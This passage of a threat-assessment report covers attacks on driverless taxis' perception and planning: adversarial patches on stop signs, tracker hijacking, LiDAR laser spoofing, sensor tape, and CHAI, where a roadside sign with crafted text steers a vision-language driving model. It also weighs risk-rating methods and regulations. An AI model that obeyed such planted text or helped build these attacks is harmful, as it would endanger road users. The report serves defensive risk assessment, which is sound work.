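Later attacks may succeed where older ones failed. In 2023, Wang and colleagues studied why attacks that hide objects had so little effect on the vehicle. According to *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks*, they found that the attacks' designers had ignored physical properties such as how quickly the car can brake and where its camera sits. Their attack, SysAdv, took these into account and raised the success rate by about 70%. However, they did not show that SysAdv transfers to other models, and they did not test it on a commercial car.

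Shen and colleagues cite an estimate by Jia and colleagues that even a 98% success rate against a detector may not be enough to affect tracking. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead targets the tracker directly, using a patch to take control of an object's track so that the object appears to move into or out of the car's path. The tracker amplifies the error by carrying the false movement into later frames. The attack worked in about 98% of digital trials and about 79% of real-world trials, in which a monitor displayed the pattern. In a driving simulator, it led to frequent collisions and unnecessary emergency stops.

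*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a similar effect without a monitor. The researchers put a fixed pattern on another vehicle. As the viewing angle changed, the model's estimate of that vehicle's position shifted smoothly, until the self-driving car predicted that the other vehicle would cut in and braked unnecessarily. A check for sudden jumps between frames would do little to detect such a gradual shift. The researchers tested only a limited set of models and driving systems, and say the effect may vary with others.

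These attacks concern other vehicles rather than signs, so they do not directly change the patch's rating, but they are a reason not to rely too heavily on the tracker. Suppose published patches fail on the taxi, so the attacker needs one that also defeats the tracker. If developing it takes an expert a month and requires restricted information about the software, the attack scores 4 points for time, 6 for expertise, 3 for knowledge and 1 for access to the sign. The total of 14 is just enough to lower feasibility from high to medium.

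The threat list should give a higher impact rating to a flood of false detections, for which it gave the possible result that the taxi "reacts late". According to the taxonomy, SlowTrack (Ma and colleagues) inserted fake objects to slow down perception, causing crashes with a 95% success rate. The taxonomy classifies this as an attack from inside the system, so it is harder to carry out than sticking a patch on a sign, but its safety impact should be rated severe.

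### Lasers at 60 km/h

Sensor fusion can also compensate for an error if the attacker manipulates only one sensor. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) found that existing attacks with false LiDAR points could not disrupt systems that combined LiDAR with a camera. The researchers then designed an attack that kept the false points consistent with the camera image. All eight perception algorithms they tested were significantly vulnerable to it, including those that used both sensors.

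An attacker can also make real objects disappear from the LiDAR data. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces the steps from such an attack to a collision. For a collision to happen, the fusion software has to rely mainly on LiDAR, and the object has to stay missing for long enough while it is close to the vehicle. The assessor can rate each condition separately.

Earlier demonstrations took place in controlled settings, so they did not show whether the attack was possible from far away on a fast-moving car. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) built equipment that finds and tracks a moving vehicle's LiDAR and aims a laser at it. They used it to carry out the attack at 60 km/h and 110 metres that the NIS Cooperation Group cites. Their method for removing objects can work even on recent LiDAR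 units that mark their own pulses to recognise false ones, but the attacker has to know something about the unit's scan timing.

The team tested removal on a vehicle running the driving software Autoware at 5 km/h, at night on a private road, to avoid damaging the facilities. The two speeds pose different difficulties for the attacker. A car at 60 km/h needs 41 metres to stop at the braking rate from Shen and colleagues' simulation. If the laser stands beside the hidden object, the attacker has to keep it aimed for about four seconds, while the car travels from 110 metres away to the braking point. At 5 km/h, aiming is easy, but the car can stop within 30 centimetres, so the object has to stay hidden almost until contact. Neither test alone covers every step from aiming the laser to a high-speed crash.

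The 60 km/h result mainly changes the assessor's rating of the window of opportunity. If an attacker needs six months, expert skill, restricted knowledge and bespoke equipment, changing the window from difficult to moderate lowers the total from 43 to 37 points, and feasibility stays very low. If a ready-made design also cut the time to a month, the total would be 24 and feasibility would rise to low.

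The patch's own rating does not change, with or without a map, because the LiDAR does not read the sign. The LiDAR could still help the taxi notice a crossing vehicle after it has missed the sign. An assessor who lowered the patch's impact rating for that reason should restore it, since a determined attacker could also interfere with the LiDAR.

### Tape on the sensor

In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors* at VehicleSec, USENIX's vehicle security conference. Laskov (2026) explains in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the attacker puts a particular kind of tape over a camera or LiDAR unit. This requires physical contact, but both sensors are on the outside of the car, and owners rarely check them.

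A driverless taxi is easier to tamper with than a private car in a garage because it stops at the kerb all day and has no driver to notice somebody touching the roof. The methods that rate only the attack vector would still give this attack very low feasibility because it is physical. The attack-potential method lets the assessor count a few seconds beside a parked taxi as easy access.

Unlike the patch, which affects every taxi at one junction, the tape affects a single taxi at every junction. The company can inspect its own sensors whenever a taxi returns to the depot, which is much simpler than inspecting the city's signs. A map that lists the stop sign would be less useful against the tape. If the tape changes where objects appear to be, as the name of the attack suggests, it could also shift the apparent positions of pedestrians and cars, which no map lists. The tape therefore needs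 its own entry in the assessment, with its impact rated severe until tests show otherwise. It gives no reason to change the rating of the patch on the sign.

### Vehicles without a separate sign recogniser

End-to-end driving models were the second most common target in the taxonomy (7 of 21 papers), after perception modules (13). In one study, Pavlitskaya and colleagues placed a printed patch at the roadside, and the vehicle steered towards it and crashed. In another, Stein and colleagues used a pattern on a billboard to make the model choose the wrong steering angle.

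The AI-to-system gap, between fooling a model and endangering the vehicle, is narrower when the model outputs driving actions directly. An attack's success rate against such a model is therefore better evidence of danger than it would be against a separate sign recogniser. The evidence is still incomplete, because one wrong steering angle may do little if the model corrects it in the next frame. To assess the danger, researchers have to let the model drive during the attack and observe where the car goes.

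Driving models that process both images and text can be attacked in a simpler way. The Decoder describes CHAI, an attack by Burbano and colleagues in which someone places a sign with misleading text in view of the camera, without needing access to the vehicle's software. CHAI first searches for wording that could act as a command, then adjusts the sign's appearance to make it more effective.

If the driverless taxi had a planner of this kind, the assessor should rate a text sign separately and treat its feasibility as high until a test showed that the planner ignored such text. A map would lower that rating only if a fixed rule outside the language model made the taxi stop. If the model itself weighed the map against the camera image, the sign's text might cause it to disregard the map.

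### The patch, rated after a vehicle test

The taxi company can now replace its assumptions about transfer with a test. It should attach several patches to a stop sign on a closed track, let the taxi drive itself at a range of speeds, and count the approaches on which it fails to stop. The earlier estimate of collisions per year should also use this failure rate, because the share of frames in which a patch fools the model would give the wrong result.

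The impact is severe in every row of the table below. The numbers are risk values from the standard's example matrix.

| Result of the company's own test | No map that lists the sign | Planner obeys a map that lists the sign |
|---|---|---|
| No test yet, or published patches make the taxi run the sign | High feasibility: 5 | Very low feasibility: 2 |
| Only patches that also defeat the tracker succeed | Medium feasibility: 4 | Very low feasibility: 2 |
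| No known patch succeeds, and an expert would need six months to develop one | Low feasibility: 3 | Very low feasibility: 2 |

The last column assumes that the attacker would also have to alter the map, at the 44 points estimated earlier, and that the map is current. If road workers put up a temporary stop sign that the map does not list, the middle column applies at that junction.

Map updates can be part of an attack. Shen and colleagues note that when a Waymo vehicle detects roadworks, it updates the map and shares the change with the rest of the fleet in real time. They found no study of attacks that use these updates. A company that relies on the map to reduce the risk from 5 to 2 should therefore assess who can change it.

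## Can the likelihood of an attack be rated reliably?

A track test can show how an adversarial patch affects a self-driving taxi, but not how likely someone is to put one up. Assessors can rate feasibility instead of likelihood, but several studies suggest that they often disagree about how hard an attack is.

### What an empty record shows

In January 2026, the NIS Cooperation Group found no recorded attack aimed directly at a vehicle's onboard AI. Anyone relying on that finding would need to check for newer incidents. Researchers have long lacked attack data. In 2014, ben Othmane, Fernando and colleagues had no attack history to work from in *Likelihoods of Threats to Connected Vehicles*, and Kamtam, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *WOLVES*, still describe such data as not readily available.

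The Group adds that such an attack would be hard to prove and attribute. If a taxi runs a patched stop sign and hits another car, investigators will find that the recogniser missed a sign, which also happens without an attacker. Somebody may have peeled off the patch by then. Unless the taxi stored its camera images, investigators will probably treat the crash as an ordinary malfunction.

The more likely attacks are to be reported, the more an assessor can learn from a lack of reports. Suppose ten attacks took place in a year, and investigators had a 5% chance of recognising and reporting each one. The chance of no reports at all would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. An assessor who had considered "no attacks" and "ten attacks" equally probable would now put the chance of no attacks at 1 / (1 + 0.6) = 62.5%, up from 50%. If investigators had a 50% chance of recognising and reporting each attack,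 the chance of no reports would be only 0.1%, and the assessor would put the chance of no attacks at about 99.9%.

The lack of recorded attacks isn't evidence of secret attacks either, since we would expect the same if nobody had tried. It may also be due to how few driverless taxis there have been to attack, in which case we can infer little from it about a larger fleet.

The Group did find incidents elsewhere in the sector. Attackers have disabled charging stations and stolen data from manufacturers' cloud systems, which have also had accidental data losses. Some people are clearly willing to attack the industry, but those who steal customer data have no obvious reason to put a patch on a stop sign.

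A taxi company could improve its own record by having its taxis save the images and alert an inspector whenever the recogniser does not report a stop sign that is on the map.

### Easy attacks and attractive attacks

ISO/SAE 21434 rates feasibility by effort, as Abouelnaga and Jakobs explain, so the attacker's motive does not come into it.

This matters when a company compares the patch with a backdoor from a coerced supplier. The patch is cheap, but it brings the attacker little except publicity or the satisfaction of causing harm. The backdoor would be very difficult for an outsider, but a government that controls the supplier already has the necessary access and may have a strategic reason to use it. The patch ranks far above the backdoor if attacks are ranked by how feasible they are for an ordinary attacker, yet the Group's experts rated the likelihood of both kinds of attack as "medium".

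There is still a good case for rating feasibility. Vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, and nobody can predict who will want to attack a taxi company in ten years' time. Engineers can at least test how much time and equipment an attack takes. But a company that has to divide a budget will guess at motives anyway, and it is better to write the guess down.

The 2014 study shows what happens when a likelihood rating leaves motive out. ben Othmane and colleagues defined the likelihood of a threat as

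L = O × S,

where O reflects how often attackers would cause the threat if they could, and S reflects how easily they could do it. They had no data for O, so they set it to 1 for every threat, on the grounds that people who invest in the means to attack will eventually use them. That left only S, which combines the five attack-potential factors with the chance that attackers obtain the access they need.

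Nine security experts gave six of seven threats, including interference with the brakes, an average rating of "very unlikely". They rated a remote change to a control unit's firmware "almost impossible". But according to ben Othmane and colleagues, "very unlikely" stands for threats that require high expertise and knowledge, and they conclude that attacks on connected vehicles are a practical threat. A manager who saw only the rating for the brakes would probably conclude that such attacks are not a practical threat.

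The study builds on the EVITA project's work from 2009 and reports that EVITA rated the likelihood of most threats "high" or "beyond high". These labels come from a scale of attack potential, on which "beyond high" normally describes an attack that takes the most effort. If EVITA used them in that sense, its ratings may largely agree with the ones from 2014, even though they look far higher.

For the patch, an assessor could rate feasibility as high (5 points), list vandals, protesters and people making videos as possible attackers, and record the frequency as unknown. This is less convenient than a one-word rating, but readers won't mistake it for a forecast.

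### One hardware step, four ratings

Feasibility ratings can also vary widely. In October 2026, Breier and Hou used the standard's attack-potential points to score four hardware attacks for different kinds of attacker. One attack uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a chip while it checks whether its software is genuine.

| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility | Risk value for major impact |
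|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attacker, working on their own unit | 17 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 27 | Very low | 1 |
| Follower with their own vehicle or a spare unit | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 11 | High | 4 |
| Follower in a repair workshop | 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 15 | Medium | 3 |
| Follower who must secretly reach someone else's vehicle | 1 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 21 | Low | 2 |

Every row covers the same chip, and knowledge of the item scores 0 throughout because the published attacks needed no confidential information. The first attacker may need months to find where and when to apply the pulse, while a later attacker repeats the published procedure with similar equipment.

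The scale exaggerates this difference. Going from one month to six adds 13 points, but the bands for medium and low feasibility are only 6 and 5 points wide. In Breier and Hou's examples, the state of published knowledge changes the total by up to 16 points and the attacker's access by up to 10.

Some attacks are much less sensitive to these assumptions. Reading data through an unlocked debugging port, a connection engineers use for testing, scores between 3 and 13 points and has high feasibility for every attacker. The feasibility of the other two attacks varies between high and medium.

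The four ratings for the pulse attack may differ because they apply to different attackers, not because assessors disagree. A mechanic with the car on a lift has an easier task than a stranger in a car park. A rating is arbitrary if the assessor doesn't say which attacker it applies to.

Breier and Hou therefore propose rules for choosing which attacker to rate. The assessor rates one who reuses an earlier attacker's work, unless evidence shows that each unit requires new work. The assessor also assumes the widest access that any attacker able to cause the damage would have. These rules are cautious, but they give many attacks the same rating. In their example of a vehicle gateway, Breier and Hou rated five of six attack paths as highly feasible. They acknowledge that they have not measured whether different analysts reach the same result.

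### Followers of attacks on learned models

Breier and Hou give values for hardware and say sensor spoofing needs its own interpretation. The distinction between first attackers and followers still helps with the patch, but it matters exactly what the follower has copied.

Someone who repeats a published attack cannot count on the success the paper reports. A paper on adversarial patches usually provides a method, and a pattern designed for one model may fail on another. Wang, Xie and colleagues were skilled researchers, but when they tried published attacks on commercial cars, 28 of their 30 tests failed.

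The likelihood rating changes if someone publishes a pattern that works on the taxi's own recogniser. Every taxi runs the same model, so the next attacker needs only a printer and access to a sign. The times and skills in this table are assumptions. Knowledge and equipment score 0 throughout.

| Attacker's position | Time | Expertise | Window | Total | Feasibility | Risk value for severe impact |
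|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must develop a new kind of patch | Six months: 17 | Expert: 6 | Easy: 1 | 24 | Low | 3 |
| Has a published method that suits this recogniser | One month: 4 | Proficient: 3 | Easy: 1 | 8 | High | 5 |
| Has a pattern that already works | One day: 0 | Layman: 0 | Easy: 1 | 1 | High | 5 |

Publication can thus raise the risk value from 3 to 5 overnight, even if the taxi has not changed. Security certification for smart cards accounts for this by scoring the effort to discover an attack separately from the effort to repeat it. ISO/SAE 21434 does not separate the two, but a taxi company could record both totals, which are 24 and 1 here.

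Companies can respond to a published adversarial patch more easily than to a published hardware attack, because they can retrain the recogniser and send out a new version, whereas a vulnerable chip may stay in a vehicle for life. The old patch may still fool the retrained recogniser, since patches sometimes transfer between models. Companies should therefore keep a collection of published patches and test every new version against them.

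Publication helps attackers much less with poisoning. Schröder and Breier planted their backdoor with existing software, so repeating that step takes little time or expertise. But each attacker still has to find a way into a particular manufacturer's training data.

A leaked model would help attackers more. If one person extracted the recogniser from a scrapped taxi and put it online, later attackers would no longer need a substitute.

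### Measuring the window of opportunity

Engineers who rate attacks professionally have also complained about inconsistency. *A supplier’s perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* (2022), by Greiner, Massierer and colleagues, describes their first months of using the standard at an automotive supplier. According to Breier and Hou's summary, they judged the attack-potential method's results to be inconsistent and often unrealistic. The window of opportunity causes particular trouble because analysts interpret it in quite different ways, and Greiner and colleagues suggest changes to the scales. This is one supplier's experience rather than a controlled comparison.

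With the patch, for example, raters could take the window of opportunity to mean the minute the attacker spends at the sign, the week before somebody removes the patch, or the few seconds in which a taxi has the sign in view. For the attacker who must develop a new kind of patch, changing the window from easy to moderate raises the total from 24 to 27, which lowers the feasibility rating to very low and the risk value from 3 to 2.

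Kamtam and colleagues estimate the window of opportunity by simulation instead of asking experts. Their case study has one attacker and one target with a Bluetooth connection, in two scenarios on different UK motorways. They combine prior information with simulated data to estimate the probability of a successful attack.

Traffic affects how long two cars stay in range of each other. Suppose the connection works within 50 metres. Two cars that pass in opposite directions at 110 km/h each are in range for about 1.6 seconds. If they travel in the same direction and one is 5 km/h faster, they are in range for 72 seconds. An expert who imagines only the first situation will rate the same attack quite differently from an expert who imagines only the second.

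Kamtam and colleagues describe the window as a metric that indicates the likelihood of an attack. More precisely, it indicates how good a chance an attacker would have once on the road with the right equipment, but not whether any such attacker exists.

For the taxi, simulation would be most useful for rating the likelihood of a laser attack on the LiDAR, because the attacker has to keep a moving target in view. Rating the patch attack doesn't require simulation, because the company can use its trip records to count how many taxis pass a sign between inspections.

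### When several people rate the same threat

The experts' ratings in the 2014 survey can be compared directly because all nine rated the same threats on the same factors. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of experts and also lists the points each answer would receive under the standard.

| Time the attacker needs | Points in the standard | Disrupting the brakes | Sending deceptive messages to the infotainment system | Changing firmware remotely |
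|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 19 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| One month | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| One day | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| A few minutes | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

For the brakes, the experts' answers on time alone differed by up to 19 points, which is more than the width of the band for high feasibility. They agreed much more on the window of opportunity, where eight of the nine chose one day.

An average hides such differences. The mean score for the brakes was 9.10, just above the boundary of 8 that separates "almost impossible" from "very unlikely". The lower end of its 95% confidence interval was 6.56, which changes the rating from "very unlikely" to "almost impossible". The same kind of change occurs for three of the seven threats. A cautious assessor would use the upper end of the interval, because a higher score means that an attack is more likely, although ben Othmane and colleagues call the lower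 end the conservative choice.

The questionnaire may also have influenced the experts more than they influenced one another, since it offered them a video of a successful attack before they began. The survey covered connected vehicles in general, not learned models.

There is more evidence on CVSS, the scoring system behind one of the standard's three feasibility methods. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to rate common types of software flaw. The users were inconsistent on several metrics, including the attack vector. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same flaws again, and 68% of this group gave different severity ratings than they had the first time.

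Wunder and colleagues found that the errors had more to do with problematic metrics than with the users' experience or knowledge of the documentation. This suggests that clearer definitions would help more than extra training. In an earlier survey of 18 experienced users, seven had trouble telling a "network" attack from an "adjacent" one. In the standard's attack-vector method, choosing "adjacent" instead of "network" lowers the feasibility rating from high to medium. The patch is even harder to classify, because none of the vectors really fits it.

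Most users had few illusions about the system. In the main survey, 85% considered CVSS inconsistent, yet 80% still found it useful.

Assessors can agree much more closely when they start from the same facts. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for AI agents, eight participants rated threats after two practice examples. The questionnaire specified which system architecture to assume for each threat. The participants matched the original rater's severity band in 111 of 120 ratings (92.5%).

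That is a strong result, but the percentage isn't corrected for chance agreement. The questionnaire always used the architecture with the highest severity band, so many answers may have fallen into the same few bands. Agreement with the original rater also doesn't show that the original rating was right.

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of security controls in 30 cases, on a scale from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly in 60% of cases and to within one level in 96.7%. Two people choosing levels at random would agree to within one level 62.5% of the time, so the 96.7% figure is less impressive than it seems. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily it penalised large differences.

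Most of these disagreements arose when documentation described a control but the assessors had nothing else to inspect. In unclear cases, they chose the lower score. A taxi company faces the same problem if a supplier's manual states that the planner follows the map but nobody has tested it. After reading the same manual, one assessor could rate the patch 5 and another could rate it 2.

None of these comparisons covers attacks on a vehicle's learned components, so a company would have to measure agreement itself. It could give two teams the same description of the taxi and the attacker, and have them rate the patch separately before discussing it. Benyahya and colleagues point out that existing TARA methods include no confidence factor for expert judgement. A manager could see how firm a rating is from even a short note such as "two assessors high, one medium".

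### What risk matrices do to the order of threats

A risk matrix can mislead even when every rating that goes into it is correct, as Louis Anthony Cox argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). For example, suppose a company calls a yearly likelihood "high" if it is 10% or more, and a loss "high" if it is €100,000 or more. Two high ratings make a high risk, and one makes a medium risk.

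| Threat | Yearly likelihood | Loss | Expected loss a year | Risk in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9%: low | €900,000: high | €81,000 | Medium |
| B | 11%: high | €110,000: high | €12,100 | High |
| C | 90%: high | €900,000: high | €810,000 | High |

The matrix ranks B above A, although A costs nearly seven times as much on average. A company that followed the matrix and could afford to prevent only one of them would wrongly choose B. The matrix also gives B and C the same rating, although C costs 67 times as much as B.

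Cox showed that risk matrices are especially unreliable when more severe events tend to be rarer, and that they can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Attacks on vehicles could well follow that pattern, with many pranks and very few acts of sabotage by governments.

Defenders of risk matrices usually say that a matrix is meant to sort priorities, not to measure risk. The expected losses in the example can be calculated only because the example supplies exact probabilities. An estimate of the number of attempts a year for the patch could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which is more than the difference between A and B. A company with a hundred threats has to choose which to examine first, and a matrix gives everyone a rule they can apply and check.

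This argument is reasonable for a first sort of the threats, but it no longer works when a company uses the result to drop threats altogether. In Breier and Hou's experience, organisations commonly reduce risks with a value of 3 or more. When the impact is severe, a patch attack that scores 24 points has a risk value of 3 and gets a defence, while one that scores 25 has a value of 2 and gets none, although no assessor can judge an attack to the nearest point. A company should therefore get a second opinion before setting aside a threat with a severe impact and a risk value of 2.

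Cox's test is difficult to apply to the standard's example matrix. The matrix uses feasibility, which is not a probability, so there is no expected loss to compare with the risk value. Mistakes in how the matrix ranks risks are therefore harder to find, though no less likely.

### When AI agents supply the time and skill

A feasibility rating is based on the tools available to attackers at a particular time. AI agents can now do much of the programming needed to design an attack, which most directly affects the scores for elapsed time and expertise. If an agent shortens six months of work to one month and lets a proficient person do what used to require an expert, the total score falls by 16 points.

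| Attack path | Total without an agent | Total with an agent | Risk value for severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing a new kind of patch for the taxi | 24: low | 8: high | Rises from 3 to 5 |
| Hiding an object from the LiDAR with a laser | 37: very low | 21: low | Rises from 2 to 3 |
| Removing the stop sign from the map | 44: very low | 28: very low | Stays at 2 |

The patch's rating changes most because almost all of the attack's difficulty lies in the design work. The laser attack still requires bespoke equipment and somebody to aim it. The map attack still requires confidential knowledge and difficult access, but an agent might help with the access. If the agent found a flaw in the map server that changed the window of opportunity from difficult to moderate, the total would fall to 22 and the risk value would rise to 3. A company that relies on the map as its main defence should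 check that case in particular.

These savings are assumptions, but a result from November 2026 shows how sensitive the scale is. An attack that ud din and Ahmed designed against a lane-keeping system requires no knowledge of how the system works. Removing the need for that knowledge cut the attack potential by 13 points, from an implied 21 to 8, and raised feasibility by two bands. The impact stayed the same, and with severe impact the risk value rises from 3 to 5. The saving came from the design of the attack, not from an AI agent.

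Feasibility ratings also have a ceiling. A patch that scores 8 points already has the highest rating, so a better agent cannot raise it. But the agent could still enable more people to make such patches, leading to more attempts, and the rating would not reflect this change.

The company can replace some of these assumptions with a measurement. Its engineers could use a current agent and a substitute model to design patches, test them on the taxi's recogniser in the laboratory, and record how long they take to find one that works. They should repeat the exercise when a much more capable agent appears, and write the date and the tools used beside the rating.

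## Do vehicle cybersecurity rules cover learned components?

A taxi company can choose how to rate the threat of an adversarial patch, but the manufacturer of its taxis may be legally required to assess that threat. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to get a national authority's approval for the cybersecurity of each vehicle type. In the EU, this requirement has applied to new types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

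Experts disagree about how well existing rules cover attacks on learned components. The NIS Cooperation Group writes that Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to show how they detect, prevent and monitor manipulated sensor inputs, but adds that type-approval rules do not cover every risk. Pavlitska and colleagues reviewed eight standards and technical documents, along with the EU AI Act, and concluded that they do not fully cover the limitations of neural networks. They did not review Regulation 155, but a similar objection applies to it. The regulation seems to have been written for ordinary software, in which an engineer can find a flaw and repair it. A sign recogniser's sensitivity to printed patterns is not in any one line of code, and retraining may reduce it without removing it.

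### What Regulation 155 demands

*UN Regulation No. 155* (United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, 2025) requires two checks. First, an authority certifies the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system, which covers a vehicle type from development until the last vehicle of that type leaves the road. The certificate lasts for up to three years. The authority then examines the vehicle type itself.

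For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment that includes interactions with external systems. It must protect the vehicle against the risks it finds, test the protection before approval, and keep data that would help investigators analyse an attack. The approval authority must refuse approval if the risk assessment is incomplete. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, notes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that these requirements map closely to ISO/SAE 21434, so a manufacturer can use its TARA as evidence.

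The authority must also test a vehicle, concentrating on the risks that the manufacturer rated as high, so the choice of rating method affects what the authority tests. The authority has reason to test a vehicle with altered signs if the manufacturer gives the patch a risk value of 5, but it may never run that test on an identical vehicle whose manufacturer calls the patch a physical attack and gives it a 2.

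### The threat list in Annex 5

Annex 5 of the Regulation contains 67 numbered examples of attacks and vulnerabilities, from corrupt staff to weak encryption keys, but none mentions machine learning. The table compares these examples with the six threats to the sign recogniser.

| Threat | Closest entry | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned dataset | 12.3: manipulation of software before an update | Partial: no mention of training data |
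| Tampered model update | 12.1: compromise of over-the-air updates | Good |
| Printed patch on the stop sign | 32.1: manipulation of the information a sensor collects | Partial: the example is a magnet near a gearbox sensor |
| Altered result between recogniser and planner | 11.1: malicious internal messages | Good |
| Flood of false detections | 24.1: denial of service | Partial: the examples are floods of messages |
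| Copied model | 19.1: extraction of proprietary software | Good for a stolen file, poor for a copy trained on the model's outputs |

The magnet and the patch both change what a sensor measures while the sensor works normally. However, entry 32.1 appears under physical manipulation of systems, and a street sign is not part of the vehicle's systems, so tape over a taxi's camera fits the entry much better.

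The NIS Cooperation Group writes that the Regulation's catalogue "explicitly includes manipulation and spoofing of sensor inputs". The catalogue does include the magnet and false satellite-navigation signals, but no entry describes a genuine image that misleads a model. The Group also quotes the phrase "manipulation of sensors and perception data", citing the Regulation, but the threat table does not contain that phrase.

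The manufacturer must still assess the patch even though it is not on the list, because it has to consider "any other relevant risk" and researchers have already deceived commercial cars with such patches. It must also find another defence when a listed one is unsuitable. For interference with sensors, Annex 5 recommends security controls on systems with remote access, but these controls would not stop a patch. Its entry on falsified driving data includes a better defence, which is to compare data from different sources. A planner can do this by checking the camera against a map.

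The duty therefore covers the adversarial patch, but enforcement is less certain. An official can find a missing Annex 5 threat by checking the list, but will notice that adversarial patches are missing only if they already know about them. UNECE requires authorities to employ people with cybersecurity skills and knowledge of automotive risk assessment. It gives three standards as examples, ISO 26262, ISO/PAS 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434, but none is specifically about machine learning.

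### Flaws that engineers can reduce but not remove

The Regulation's definitions are broad enough to cover learned models. A vulnerability is any weakness that a threat can exploit. A mitigation is a measure that reduces risk, so retraining that halves an adversarial patch's success rate is a mitigation even though the weakness remains.

Other passages fit ordinary software better. Entry 28.1, for example, concerns software bugs and recommends testing to confirm that "known bad code" is absent. A manufacturer can show that a particular bug is gone, but for a learned model it can show only that the adversarial patches it tried now work less often. Pavlitska and colleagues distinguish shortcomings caused by poor data or labels, which better training can often fix, from those inherent in neural networks. They suggest that vulnerability to adversarial inputs may be at least partly inherent.

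The difficulty is deciding how much mitigations must reduce risk, because the Regulation requires them to be "proportionate" but gives no figure. Before an authority first grants approvals under a particular method, however, it must describe that method, including its minimum performance levels, to other authorities in a secure database. They then have 14 days to comment. Without waiting for an amendment, an authority could use this procedure to set a limit for learned components, such as the largest share of approaches to a stop sign on which known adversarial patches may make a vehicle run it.

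The Regulation can also be amended. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations, lists a 2024 amendment that improved the examples of spoofing. In spring 2026, national experts discussed add-on equipment, approval of separate components, software numbering and the risks posed by operators. Operator risks matter to a taxi company that buys its vehicles, because the Regulation covers risks from suppliers and the company is a customer. The UK pointed out that an attacker who broke into an operator's systems could send unauthorised requests to its vehicles, and proposed dealing with this through Annex 5. Experts could add evasion and poisoning attacks to the annex in the same way.

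### How the EU AI Act reaches vehicles

Article 15 of the AI Act requires protection, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples, attacks that Annex 5 omits. However, these requirements do not apply directly to a driverless taxi, because only a few of the Act's articles apply to the group of products that includes vehicles.

Article 109 of the *EU AI Act* amends the EU's General Safety Regulation for vehicles. When the European Commission adopts detailed rules for automated vehicles that concern AI safety components, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "into account". Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 already sets detailed rules for approving fully driverless vehicles, including robotaxis. If the Commission revised them, it would have to consider the Act's requirements for robustness and cybersecurity. It could then require a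 test on altered road signs, but the phrase "into account" leaves it considerable freedom.

The sign recogniser counts as a safety component under the Act's amended definition, which includes any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety. A learned model that recommends music to passengers would not qualify merely because it is in a vehicle.

The timetable has changed since the NIS Cooperation Group published its assessment, which gives 2 August 2027 for full implementation of the rules on AI and vehicle type approval. The amending law, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and has two effects on that date:

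- The high-risk requirements for AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before.
- Articles 102 to 110, including the one on automated vehicles, have applied since 27 July 2026.

The Commission therefore already has to consider the requirements whenever it writes new rules of this kind, but Article 109 sets no deadline for doing so. The old date, August 2027, is easy to repeat by mistake because the opening recital of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official version of the amending law, still mentions it in describing the earlier timetable.

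Technical standards are also late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The rest are still in development. The Commission therefore has no finished harmonised standard on robustness to copy into vehicle rules.

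A supplier may have different duties from a vehicle manufacturer. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, excludes vehicles because Regulation 155 covers them. The NIS Cooperation Group says the Act applies to components sold separately, other than spare parts. A firm that sells a sign recogniser separately could therefore fall under the Act, while a manufacturer that builds its own does not.

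### American and Chinese rules

The United States has no comparable approval before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary. But the 2022 version of that guidance is more explicit about learned components than Annex 5, advising manufacturers to consider modified road signs and false positives in machine learning.

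From model year 2027, a binding US Commerce Department rule prohibits certain connected vehicles with automated driving software from companies linked to China or Russia. The rule could reduce the risk of a coerced supplier inserting a backdoor, but it doesn't protect against adversarial patches, which can deceive an American sign recogniser just as easily.

China's mandatory standard GB 44495-2024 is closer to Regulation 155. It has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026 and will apply to already approved types from January 2028. It requires a cybersecurity management system and sets technical requirements for external connections, communications, software updates and data. A tampered model update falls under these headings, but a patch on a street sign does not fit any of them well.

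### ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/SAE PAS 8475

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles, deals with learned models more directly. Pavlitska and colleagues call it the most comprehensive guidance on machine-learning risks among the documents they reviewed. (ISO published it in December 2024; their table wrongly gives 2022.) The specification treats robustness and the ability to generalise as safety-related properties of a model. It recommends redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation (adding altered examples to the training data). For the sign recogniser, this could mean checking its output against a map, testing it with patches and training it on altered signs.

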